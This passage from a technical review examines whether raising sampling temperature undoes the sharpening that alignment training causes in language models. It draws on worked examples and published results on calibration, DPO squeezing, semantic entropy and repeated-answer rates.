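After training, the two questions look almost the same, but the temperatures that would restore them differ by a factor of four. A temperature of 1/β, here 10, cancels β in the reward term, so both questions end up near the raters' own 60–40 split. The disagreement that returns is mostly between people about which answer they like. Nobody could sample this way in practice, because a temperature of 10 on every token would fill the answer with unlikely tokens.

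Alignment may also sharpen answers that raters never compared. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions. The aligned models they studied tended to concentrate probability on one option, whether or not it was right. If this side effect sharpens the answer distributions for all questions by a similar power, a single temperature could correct it. The formula for the optimum gives no reason to expect the power to be similar across questions, so it has to be measured.

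### Squeezing under direct preference optimization

The path that training takes can sharpen a distribution in ways that the optimum doesn't predict. Direct preference optimization lowers the probability of a rejected answer, and the probability it removes has to go somewhere. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for each token's score. At each position in the rejected answer, one training step changes the score of token v in proportion to

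π(v) − 1 if v is the rejected token, and π(v) otherwise

The rejected token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The most likely token's score rises most, and the softmax lowers the probability of tokens whose scores rose less. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

We can see how large the effect can be in an example with four tokens, where we reject the least likely one and apply one step of size 1 directly to the scores.

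| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.253 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.062 |
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The leading token gained 0.083 in probability, but the rejected token had only 0.010 to begin with. Most of the gain came from the second and third tokens, which were never marked as bad in training.

Ren and Sutherland prove that in logistic regression, a simpler model, the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. The remaining options tend to lose probability too. The effect is strongest when the rejected option was already unlikely, which is common when the answer pairs come from people or other models. Training on the model's own samples weakens the effect.

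They then tested language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. During direct preference optimization, the probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and all the other answers they tracked fell, except for the sequence made up of the model's top choice at each position. The log-likelihood of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The squeezing was weaker when they first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones less unlikely. This supports their account of the cause.

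*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same pattern and explains why the standard DPO objective permits it. DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the gap can widen while both become less likely, and the objective does not control where the lost probability goes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the pattern to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Both papers propose remedies applied during training.

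The case for raising temperature is stronger under squeezing than under a reward that singles out one answer, because squeezing strengthens whatever the model already preferred and keeps all tokens except the rejected one in the same order. A higher temperature therefore pushes in the right direction, but no single temperature reverses the step exactly. In the example, restoring the odds between the leading and second tokens takes T = 1.43, while restoring those between the second and third takes only T = 1.17. Real training repeats such steps over thousands of prompts and also pushes the preferred answers up, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller.

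### Heating tokens and heating whole answers

All the formulas for the optimum concern probabilities of whole answers, but sampling software applies the temperature to one token at a time, which gives different results from applying it to whole answers.

Suppose an answer starts with token A, with probability 0.9, or token B, with probability 0.1. A has only one possible continuation and B has ten equally likely ones, so each answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.01. Applying T = 2 to whole answers takes the square root of each answer's probability. The A answer gets a weight of 0.949, and the ten B answers get 0.1 each, or 1 in total, so B's share is 0.51. Applying T = 2 to each token instead takes the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 at the first step, which are 0.949 and 0.316, so B's share is only 0.25. The ten continuations are equally likely at any temperature, so the second step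 doesn't change this.

In general, heating tokens gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ Z₂ … Z_L), with Z_t = Σ_v p(v | y₁, …, y_{t−1})^(1/T)

Applying temperature T to whole answers divides every answer's rescaled probability by the same constant, whereas applying it to tokens divides by a separate constant, Z_t, at each position. When T is above 1, Z_t is larger at positions where many tokens are plausible, so token-level temperature gives answers that pass through those positions less probability than answer-level temperature does.

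Applying temperature to tokens rather than whole answers causes a problem even in the favourable case, where training only sharpened the distribution. If training squares the probability of each whole answer in the example, following the typicality formula, the A answer gets a weight of 0.81 and the ten B answers get 0.0001 each. B's share then falls from 10% to 0.12%. Applying T = 2 to whole answers restores the 10%, but applying it to each token raises B's share to only 3.4%. Restoring the 10% would take a temperature of about 3.05 at the first token.

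If the ten B answers are ten wordings of one claim, sharpening has nearly eliminated a claim that the reference model made one time in ten, because its probability was spread over many phrasings. Token-level temperature then restores less of it than the formula predicts. Heating whole answers without sharpening them first inflates such a claim instead. In the original example, it raised B from 10% to 51%, and if the B answers are all rewordings, it did so only because the claim can be worded ten ways. Neither sharpening nor heating acts on meanings, which are what semantic entropy counts.

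Changing the temperature doesn't change which tokens are more likely than others, so it also can't undo a change that training made to their ranking. If training swapped the two most likely first words of an answer, or pushed a token out of the k that top-k sampling keeps, that change persists at every temperature.

Raising the temperature can still change the most common answer, because several tokens may lead to the same one. Suppose one first token has a probability of 0.55 and leads to answer A, while two others, at 0.25 and 0.20, both lead to answer B. At T = 2, A's share falls to 0.44 and B becomes the majority, although the three tokens stay in the same order. This reversal depends on how many first tokens lead to each answer, so it isn't evidence that the base model's preferences have returned.

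When an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, applying a temperature to the token distribution is the same as applying it to the distribution over answers. This is not generally true of longer answers, so a temperature that corrects a model's multiple-choice confidence may not correct its confidence in answers it writes out.

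## What a temperature fitted to held-out answers achieves

To find out whether a single temperature can correct an aligned model, researchers fit one. They take a held-out set of questions with known answers and look for the temperature that makes the correct answers most probable:

T\* = argmin_T − Σ_i log p_T(y_i | x_i)

where y_i is the correct answer to question x_i, and p_T is the model's distribution at temperature T. They then measure the result on other questions. Suppose a model always gives its chosen answer to two-option questions a probability of 95% but is right only 80% of the time. The fitted temperature has to reduce odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, so it is ln 19 / ln 4 = 2.12. An underconfident model would get a fitted temperature below 1.

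### One temperature for an early assistant

The best-known result of this kind is in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which is mostly about Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. In a quick experiment, the researchers also tested an assistant they had trained from these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations.

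They used the same temperature for all three, as one would expect if training had mainly sharpened the distribution. They also point to earlier tests of gender bias, in which the trained assistant scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. But they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix. The result is a favourable case from one training recipe in 2022, so later models need their own tests.

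### Why lettered options are weaker evidence

Kadavath and colleagues got their best calibration when the model saw lettered options and answered with a letter. They consider it crucial that the model sees the options before it answers. Otherwise, it would have to divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other way to give the same answer, and they would not expect the result to be calibrated.

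A multiple-choice question also supplies three plausible alternatives, whereas a model that writes its own answer can usefully disagree with itself only if it can produce one. The model only has to weigh the given options against each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and their largest model was biased against choosing the new option. Good calibration over a given list therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can tell whether any answer on the list is right.

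A fitted temperature can also improve calibration without improving discrimination, and with only two options it cannot improve discrimination. With more options, raising the temperature can change the model's confidence in its answer to one question relative to its answer to another. Suppose the top answers to two questions both have a probability of 0.70. On the first question a single rival has the other 0.30, while on the second, three rivals have 0.10 each. At T = 2.5, the first top answer falls to 0.58 and the second to 0.42. Whether this difference helps to find errors depends on whether wrong answers tend to have more rivals. Kadavath and colleagues report calibration curves for the assistant at the raised temperature, which don't show whether it helps.

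### When calibration is recoverable

Later assistants were harder to calibrate by fitting a temperature. In a 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues studied four openly released aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose these models partly because their calibration was poor, and excluded the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. They fitted a temperature to minimise calibration error and compared this with fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three collections. They tested both methods on 2,000 questions from the same collections and 2,000 from a fourth, ARC-Challenge.

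| Model | Same collections: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

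On the same collections, the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. On ARC-Challenge the reduction ranged from 12% for Olmo 2 to 74% for Vicuna. Fine-tuning left less error than the temperature did in six of the eight comparisons and slightly raised accuracy on the original collections, for example from 62.3% to 64.1% for the Llama model. A temperature can't change accuracy here because it doesn't change which option is most likely.

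Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. They define a critical threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error. They call the range below this threshold the calibratable regime, where perfect calibration need not lower accuracy. They conclude that aligned models are typically in this range, because fine-tuning improved calibration and accuracy together. Heavier fine-tuning raised the Llama model's accuracy to 83.4% but left a calibration error of 0.090, which they interpret as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold.

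The theory is of limited practical use because nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given model. Xiao and colleagues leave this as an open problem, so in practice they infer the regime from how well the repair worked. The theory also covers only whether a calibrated model of equal accuracy exists, not whether changing the temperature can produce one. Zero calibration error is a weak target by itself, since a model that assigns 25% to each of four options achieves it.

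Studies disagree about which stage of training damages calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute more of the damage to instruction tuning than to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that direct preference optimization caused the damage in the Mistral family they tested. If each stage changes the distribution in a different way, a single temperature has to correct their combined effect.

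Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback disturbs calibration by different amounts in different places. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, they train a small additional network to predict a separate temperature for each token. If uneven sharpening were the main obstacle, this method should do better than a single temperature.

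### The experiment on written answers

Lamb and colleagues ran the most thorough test on answers that models write themselves. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B (which they call Mistral), all instruction-tuned models from 2024, on three question sets. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the models saw ten example questions with answers and had to answer from memory. On SQuAD, they saw four examples and the passage that contained the answer, so they got about 95% of the questions right.

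The procedure for each model and question set was as follows:

1. Fit the temperature on about 60,000 questions with reference answers, starting from T = 1.
2. Choose between several versions of the fit by their Brier score on 2,000 further questions.
3. Draw ten samples for each of 2,000 test questions and sort them into semantic clusters.
4. Compute the confidence in each cluster, and the entropy over the clusters.

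The versions in step 2 optimise different objectives. One maximises the log-probability of the reference answer. The other, which Xie and colleagues introduced, rewards high probability only where the model's top token matches the reference. Otherwise it rewards a flatter distribution, which pushes the temperature up.

Lamb and colleagues compute confidence in seven ways. The simplest is the share of the ten samples that fall in a cluster, and the other six also use the probabilities the model gives its answers. They choose the temperature separately for each measure, so one model can have several fitted temperatures on the same question set.

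Of the 63 fitted temperatures listed in the paper, 58 are above 1 and the other five are exactly 1.00. The highest is 2.41. The next table gives the fitted temperatures for the count-based measure, and its calibration error at those temperatures and under two fixed settings, labeled Base and SE in the paper.

| Model | Questions | Fitted T | Error, Base | Error, SE | Error, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
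| Llama | TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen | SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Mistral | Natural Questions | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
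| Mistral | SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

The fitted temperature improved calibration most on Natural Questions, where the models were most overconfident. On SQuAD, where calibration was already good, it slightly increased calibration error.

### A probable mix-up of labels

In this experiment, "Base" means the instruction-tuned model at T = 1, not a base model. Farquhar and colleagues used that temperature. "SE" means the same model at T = 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues used. The paper's project page, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2025), gives the same two values.

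If these labels are right, raising Qwen's temperature on TriviaQA from 0.5 to 1 increased its calibration error from 0.165 to 0.308, and raising it to 1.80 reduced the error to 0.080. That would be odd, because an overconfident model should become less confident at each step, so its error should fall until its confidence is right and rise only after that. Switching the two labels makes the error fall from 0.308 to 0.165 to 0.080, as expected. Every other row of the table then also makes sense, including the Mistral results on SQuAD, where the error rises throughout because the model becomes underconfident.

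The Mistral results on TriviaQA support this explanation. For five of the seven measures, the fitted temperature was 1.00, so those results should match whichever fixed setting actually used T = 1. Four of the five nearly match the SE row. For example, the calibration errors are 0.100 and 0.100 on one measure, and 0.056 and 0.055 on another. The fifth doesn't match (0.080 and 0.053).

Lamb and colleagues also tested Platt scaling, which multiplies each token's score by its own factor and adds a constant. The results support the same conclusion. They trained it with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the temperature, so it may not have moved far from T = 1 if it started, as is usual, from the model's own scores. Its results are close to the SE row almost everywhere. On TriviaQA, for instance, Qwen's calibration error was 0.170 with Platt scaling and 0.165 in the SE row.

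The most likely explanation is that the paper switched the two labels, so that SE is really T = 1. This is an inference from the published numbers, and neither the paper nor the project page mentions an error. The fitted temperatures come from a separate table and are almost all above 1 whether or not the labels were switched. A switch would change the estimate of how much a model gains from moving above the usual setting of T = 1.

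A fitted temperature above 1 also doesn't prove that alignment training sharpened the model. Lamb and colleagues fitted no temperatures to base models, so they have nothing to compare these values with. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are nearly always well calibrated at T = 1 on direct answers, which suggests that temperatures fitted to base models would be close to 1. However, the fit also depends on wording. A model that is sure of the fact but favors the answer "Washington" is penalized if the reference says "George Washington", and a higher temperature reduces that penalty.

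### How much better the samples mark errors

Calibration is only indirect evidence that disagreement is informative, so the AUROC of semantic entropy matters more. Lamb and colleagues report it for Qwen. The next table gives the count-based version, first when the graded answer comes from the largest cluster and then when it is the greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most likely token.

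| Questions | Answer graded | Base | SE | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Largest cluster | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| TriviaQA | Greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | Largest cluster | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| Natural Questions | Greedy | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | Largest cluster | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| SQuAD | Greedy | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

The fitted temperature has the highest AUROC in all six rows. If the labels are right, moving from T = 1 to the fitted temperature raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.087 when the answer came from the largest cluster. If the labels are switched, most of that improvement came from moving from 0.5 to 1, and moving from 1 to 1.80 added only 0.019.

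The rows that grade the greedy answer are the cleaner test, because the graded answers are the same at every temperature. In those rows, the fitted temperature adds 0.016 over the SE row on TriviaQA, 0.009 on Natural Questions and 0.054 on SQuAD. When the largest cluster is graded instead, the gain on SQuAD is 0.114. Part of the difference could come from new, easily detected errors that raising the temperature introduces into the largest cluster.

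The gain on SQuAD also depends on only about 110 wrong answers, because Qwen gets 94.4% of the 2,000 test questions right. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of almost 0.03 by a standard approximation, compared with the 0.007 that Lamb and colleagues report from four repeated runs. Using the same questions at each temperature cancels some of this uncertainty, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain than it appears from the table.

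On Natural Questions with the greedy answer graded, the fitted temperature did better than the SE row on only two of the seven measures. It did worse on the other five, by 0.002 to 0.008. These differences are small but close in size to the gains on the two measures where it did better.

For Llama and Mistral, Lamb and colleagues report the AUROC of the confidence in the largest cluster instead of the entropy. With the count-based measure, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.832 in the SE row to 0.852 on TriviaQA, from 0.737 to 0.746 on Natural Questions, and from 0.737 to 0.804 on SQuAD. Mistral's barely changed on TriviaQA (0.842 to 0.843). On Natural Questions, Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.087 to 0.055, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.748 to 0.728, so the fitted temperature made its confidence more accurate on average but less useful for picking out its errors.

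According to the paper's abstract, temperature scaling consistently improves both calibration and discrimination. For discrimination, that is a fair description relative to the Base row but not the SE row. If SE is really T = 1, raising the temperature above the default improved discrimination modestly for two models and hardly at all for the third.

Varying the temperature from token to token didn't help either. With the largest cluster graded, Xie and colleagues' method scored 0.843 for Qwen on TriviaQA, 0.759 on Natural Questions and 0.579 on SQuAD, below the single temperature each time. Lamb and colleagues found that the method often reached a training loss near zero but did worse on the test questions. They suggest that it overfits to filler words and punctuation, which are much more common than the words that carry the answer. Uneven sharpening could still be limiting the results,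 because the method may have failed to learn the right temperatures.

### Whether the new samples are real alternatives

The improvement in AUROC fits the idea that a higher temperature reveals second choices that ten samples at T = 1 would miss. It could also come partly from incoherent text. Lamb and colleagues describe ordinary random sampling and don't mention truncation, and a temperature of 2.41 makes many unlikely tokens more probable. They discard anything after the first direct answer, which removes some incoherent text, but they don't report how many of the high-temperature samples were coherent. Incoherence probably isn't the whole explanation, because answers of only a few words leave little room for it.

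The researchers checked the clustering on ten Llama answers to each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. Claude 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, judged the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its judgements. The clustering was 94% accurate. Most of the errors came from refusals and remarks such as "I am not sure, but...", which the classifier put in separate clusters although they all expressed the same lack of knowledge. These false splits could raise the AUROC, since a model presumably makes such remarks more often on questions it can't answer, but a reader would learn of the same doubt from a single sample.

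The number of samples mattered less. When Lamb and colleagues drew between 5 and 25 answers per question from Llama, the AUROC stayed about the same, and calibration improved little beyond ten samples. So if raising the temperature helps, drawing a few more samples would not give the same benefit.

### Labelled questions and short answers

Fitting the temperature requires labelled questions like the ones users will ask. The fitted value differs between question sets for the same model, from 1.26 to 2.00 for Llama and from 1.09 to 1.70 for Mistral. This is less favourable than the 2022 result, in which a single temperature of 2.5 worked on three evaluations. Lamb and colleagues defend fitting a temperature for each task as standard practice, comparing it to the light fine-tuning that developers already do to adapt models to new domains. That is reasonable for a company that answers one kind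 of question, but a general assistant gets many kinds that nobody has labelled in advance.

Fitting a single temperature should take fewer than 60,000 labelled questions, though Lamb and colleagues don't report how well smaller sets would do. A developer with that many could also train an error detector. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA, and the trained model makes it without sampling. This isn't directly comparable with Qwen's 0.853, since the models and the definitions of an error differ. The trained predictor also did much worse on other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.624 on GSM8K. Still, having labelled questions makes a fitted temperature harder to justify, because heated samples then have to be compared with methods that use the same labels and need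 less computation per question.

These results all come from lettered options or answers of a few words. Lamb and colleagues chose short answers because it is clear whether they are right, and they point out that calibration is hard to define for a summary that is partly correct. Xiao and colleagues leave written answers to future work. A temperature fitted to short answers may also be too high for long ones, because each additional token is another chance to sample an unlikely one. If the higher temperature gave every token a 1% chance of derailing the text, 95% of five-token answers would avoid this, but only 13% of 200-token answers would.

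## How often one answer repeats at high temperature

The second premise in the case for raising the temperature is that it brings back different answers from an aligned model, not just different wording. The results for fitted temperatures don't settle this, because a higher temperature can improve the AUROC while many questions still get the same answer every time. The single-cluster rate measures this repetition directly. The most detailed figures come from Liu, an independent researcher who ran about 25 small experiments on one Apple computer. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and almost all were compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory.

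### From T = 0.3 to T = 1.5

In the temperature experiment, Liu drew five answers to each of 50 TruthfulQA questions at each of four temperatures, then counted the questions at each temperature for which all five answers fell into one cluster. The model was apparently Qwen3-14B, the main aligned model in the study.

| Temperature | Single-cluster rate | Questions out of 50 | Clusters per question |
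|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 31 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 23 | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21 | 2.16 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 19 | 2.42 |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.3 to T = 1, where uncertainty researchers often sample already, produced differing answers on ten more questions. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 added only two. With 50 questions, the true rate at T = 1.5 could be between about 26% and 52%, so the experiment can't distinguish a small effect above T = 1 from none. It also reports no AUROC for any temperature, so it doesn't show whether the model was wrong on the questions where its answers began to differ.

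A moderate increase in temperature might do so little because the leading answer is already very probable. For a rough estimate, suppose each of the 21 questions that repeat at T = 1 comes down to one choice between two answers, with the same odds on every question. For 19 of them to repeat at T = 1.5, the leading answer needs a probability of about 98% at that temperature, or 99.7% at T = 1. Getting half of the 21 questions to split with five samples would then take a temperature of about 3.1. In the rainbow example, unlikely tokens had nearly half the total probability at about that temperature. The estimate rests on only the two questions that stopped repeating, and real odds vary between questions.

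Truncation may also have limited the effect of temperature. Liu says the main samples were drawn with nucleus sampling but gives no value of p for them. If truncation removed the alternative answers before sampling, a looser setting might have produced more than one answer on more questions.

Drawing more samples at T = 1 didn't lower the single-cluster rate much. Over all 790 questions, it was 46.3% with three samples, 41.9% with five, and 40.0% with either seven or ten.

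Liu draws the stronger conclusion that alternative decoding cannot undo the repetition, based on another test with ten samples for each of 200 questions. The rate was 28.5% at T = 1, 30.0% at T = 0.7, 30.0% with top-p at 0.95 and 33.5% with top-p at 0.9. All three alternatives narrow the distribution, so they should increase repetition if they have any effect. The test includes no temperature above 1, so it can't support a conclusion about raising temperature.

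Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cut the average number of clusters from 3.58 to 2.96, a loss of 124 clusters over the 200 questions, yet only three more questions ended up with a single cluster. Those three can account for at most 27 of the lost clusters, so most of the loss was on questions that already had several. If raising the temperature has the opposite effect, it mainly adds answers to questions where the model already gave different ones, and any measure of average diversity will overstate how much it helps on questions where the model repeats one answer.

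### When two answers count as the same

These rates depend heavily on the rule for merging answers. In the temperature experiment and most others, Liu merges answers with similar spelling. Two answers merge if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of adjacent characters found in either answer appear in both. They can also merge through a third answer that resembles both.

Shared spelling is an unreliable measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. "Napoleon died in 1821" and "Napoleon died in 1825" share 18 of 20 pairs, or 90%, so the rule would merge them even though they contradict each other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" share only 4 of 18, or 22%, so the rule would count them as different. Liu calls the rule conservative because it finds less repetition than embeddings do, but it can still merge conflicting answers.

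Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Liu merged answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A third approach was the entailment method of Kuhn and colleagues, with classifiers of three sizes. The rules give very different rates at T = 1:

| Rule for merging | All 790 questions | First 200 questions |
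|---|---|---|
| Shared character pairs | 40.0% | 28.5% |
| Embeddings | 79.0% | 71.5% |
| Entailment, three classifiers | Not tested | 6.0% to 9.0% |

Liu thinks the embeddings are closest to the truth. On 322 of the 790 questions, clustering the answers by character pairs gave 3.3 clusters on average, while clustering by embeddings gave only one, which suggests that the model changed its wording but not its meaning. For instance, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, it explained in ten different ways that they pass through harmlessly. The 322 questions are about two-thirds of those on which the answers differed by character pairs. If the embeddings are right, many of the differences in the temperature experiment could also be rewordings, including those on the two questions that split above T = 1.

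The entailment results suggest the opposite. Liu argues that entailment splits answers too readily, because two answers with the same main claim but different details don't imply each other. This is probably true of answers that are a sentence or two long. In a check of 30 questions with one embedding cluster each, only 19% of the answer pairs implied each other in both directions, compared with 9% for 20 questions with several clusters. The entailment classifier therefore distinguished the two groups to some extent but rejected most of the individual matches. Embeddings have the opposite weakness, since two sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they disagree.

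The threshold matters almost as much as the choice of rule. On 50 questions answered by Mistral 7B, raising the embedding threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the single-cluster rate from 78% to 14%. With a second embedding model, the rate for the same answers fell from 92% to 52%. Liu treats the high rates at 0.85 as independent confirmation. However, the two embedding models' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03). A correlation is hard to detect when nearly every question has one cluster, but the result is no evidence that the two models find repeated answers on the same questions.

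Some of the figures also contradict each other. In the main text, the single-cluster rate by character pairs rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. In the appendix, it falls from 59% to 29% between 0.2 and 0.6. Only a fall makes sense, because a stricter threshold merges fewer answers. For Mistral 7B, the rate is 1.0% on 200 questions at a threshold of 0.4. But in a compression test on 30 questions, the same model's rate is 63.3% at the stricter threshold of 0.6, or 26.7% with 8-bit compression. The answers in that test had an average similarity of about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.4 would have merged nearly all of them.

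Without a better measurement, a single-cluster rate is most useful for comparing models or temperatures under one fixed clustering rule, and its absolute level means little. There doesn't appear to be any independent replication or published criticism of the study yet.

### Base models and aligned models

Liu compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions at T = 1, using the same compression and merging answers by character pairs. The base model had a single-cluster rate of 1.0% and averaged 9.26 clusters from ten samples, while the aligned model had a rate of 28.5% and averaged 3.58.

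The difference is large, and compression can't explain it. But we would expect an average of 9.26 clusters if almost every answer were worded differently, regardless of what the answers claimed. Liu reports that the base model's answers made sense and reflected real differences in what it had learned. The comparisons by embeddings and entailment don't cover the base model, though, so it's unclear how much of the variety that alignment removed was in meaning rather than wording.

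Two other model families have public versions from each stage of training, which allows a comparison of the stages.

| Family | Stage | Single-cluster rate | Clusters per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | Direct preference optimization | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
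| Tulu 3 | Preference optimization and verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that direct preference optimization causes the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr family, the rates amount to zero, three and eight of 200 questions, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of clusters about as much as preference optimization did. In the Tulu 3 family, the average number of clusters rose after preference optimization, and only one question had a single cluster. Qwen3's developers haven't released a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody can run the same comparison on the model with by far the most repetition.

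The rates for aligned models run from 0.5% for Tulu 3 to 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, with Mistral 7B at 1.0%, Zephyr at 4.0% and Llama 3.2 3B at 5.5%. By this measure, four of the five have little repetition for temperature to undo, but Mistral 7B repeats itself on most questions when its answers are compared by embeddings. Finding out whether a given model needs a higher temperature therefore requires measuring that model, using a merging rule suited to its answers.

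Answer length also changes the rates. Most of the experiments cut answers off at 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit for Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 32% (16 questions) at 40 tokens to 10% (five) at 100 and 8% (four) at 200. (The text also states that five questions had a single cluster at all three lengths. That and the count of four at 200 tokens can't both be right.) Part of the decrease is an artifact, because longer texts tend to share a smaller proportion of their character pairs. The rest could be extra detail or real disagreement that the 40-token limit had cut off.

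The abstract gives a much higher rate for 200-token answers, 33.5%, and contrasts it with 0% for the base model. However, the 33.5% was measured with embeddings, on Mistral 7B and 200 questions, while the 0% was measured with character pairs. The same experiment also compares the 33.5% with the 79% for short answers, which was measured on Qwen3-14B. Because of these differences, neither comparison isolates the effect it is meant to measure.

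Repetition also occurs outside TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. When Mistral 7B's sampled answers were clustered by embeddings, all the answers to a question fell into one cluster for 58% of 200 questions from WebQuestions, a collection of factual queries typed into Google.

### Information left in the token scores

For 40% of questions, clustering by character pairs put all the sampled answers in one cluster. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.500. Liu found that token entropy, measured on one greedy answer per question, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on them. Clustering by embeddings put all the answers in one cluster for 79% of questions, and token entropy had an AUROC of 0.593 on those.

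The model's token scores contain some information about which repeated answers are wrong, but ten samples at T = 1 don't show it. This is the study's best support for trying a higher temperature.

The signal is weak, however. An AUROC of 0.603 on about 316 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The labels come from a 3-billion-parameter language model, whose labels matched those based on the reference answers 77% of the time. Over all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.599 with the model's labels and 0.571 with labels based on word overlap, and another table in the study lists 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. In 12 of the 24 TruthfulQA categories tested, the signal was reversed, with wrong answers tending to have lower token entropy than right ones.

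Some of the signal may also come from answer length. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, adding token entropy to a model that predicted errors from length brought no significant improvement (p = 0.38). Token entropy did better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849. Declining the half of the questions with the highest token entropy raised Qwen3-14B's GSM8K accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, while declining the half with the longest answers raised it to 96.0%.

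Other evidence suggests that alignment leaves useful information in the token scores. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) reports that entropy tracked correctness better in instruction-tuned models than in base models from the same family. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the strength of this relationship varied between 0.60 and 0.75 across temperatures from 0.2 to 1, with no clear trend.

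Even if the information is there, raising the temperature may not produce different answers, because much of the token entropy can come from choices between synonyms. In the watermelon example, a higher temperature would make the model switch more often between "pass through" and "travel through", which would not help the reader learn whether seeds are harmless.

The branching factor measures how much room a model has for different answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which the branching factor fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in aligned ones. Liu gives an average token entropy of 0.19 for TruthfulQA, which corresponds to a branching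 factor of 1.2 if the unit is nats. In the Zephyr family, average entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 after preference optimization, or from 3.2 plausible tokens to 2.2. Zephyr thus still had more plausible tokens at each step than Qwen3-14B, and it also repeated itself less.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* argues that decoding settings have little effect on aligned models because their low branching factor leaves few viable continuations to remove. This explanation fits truncation best, but it also applies to temperature. If a model chooses between two tokens at each step, with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%, its branching factor is 1.2, and raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases it only to 1.4.

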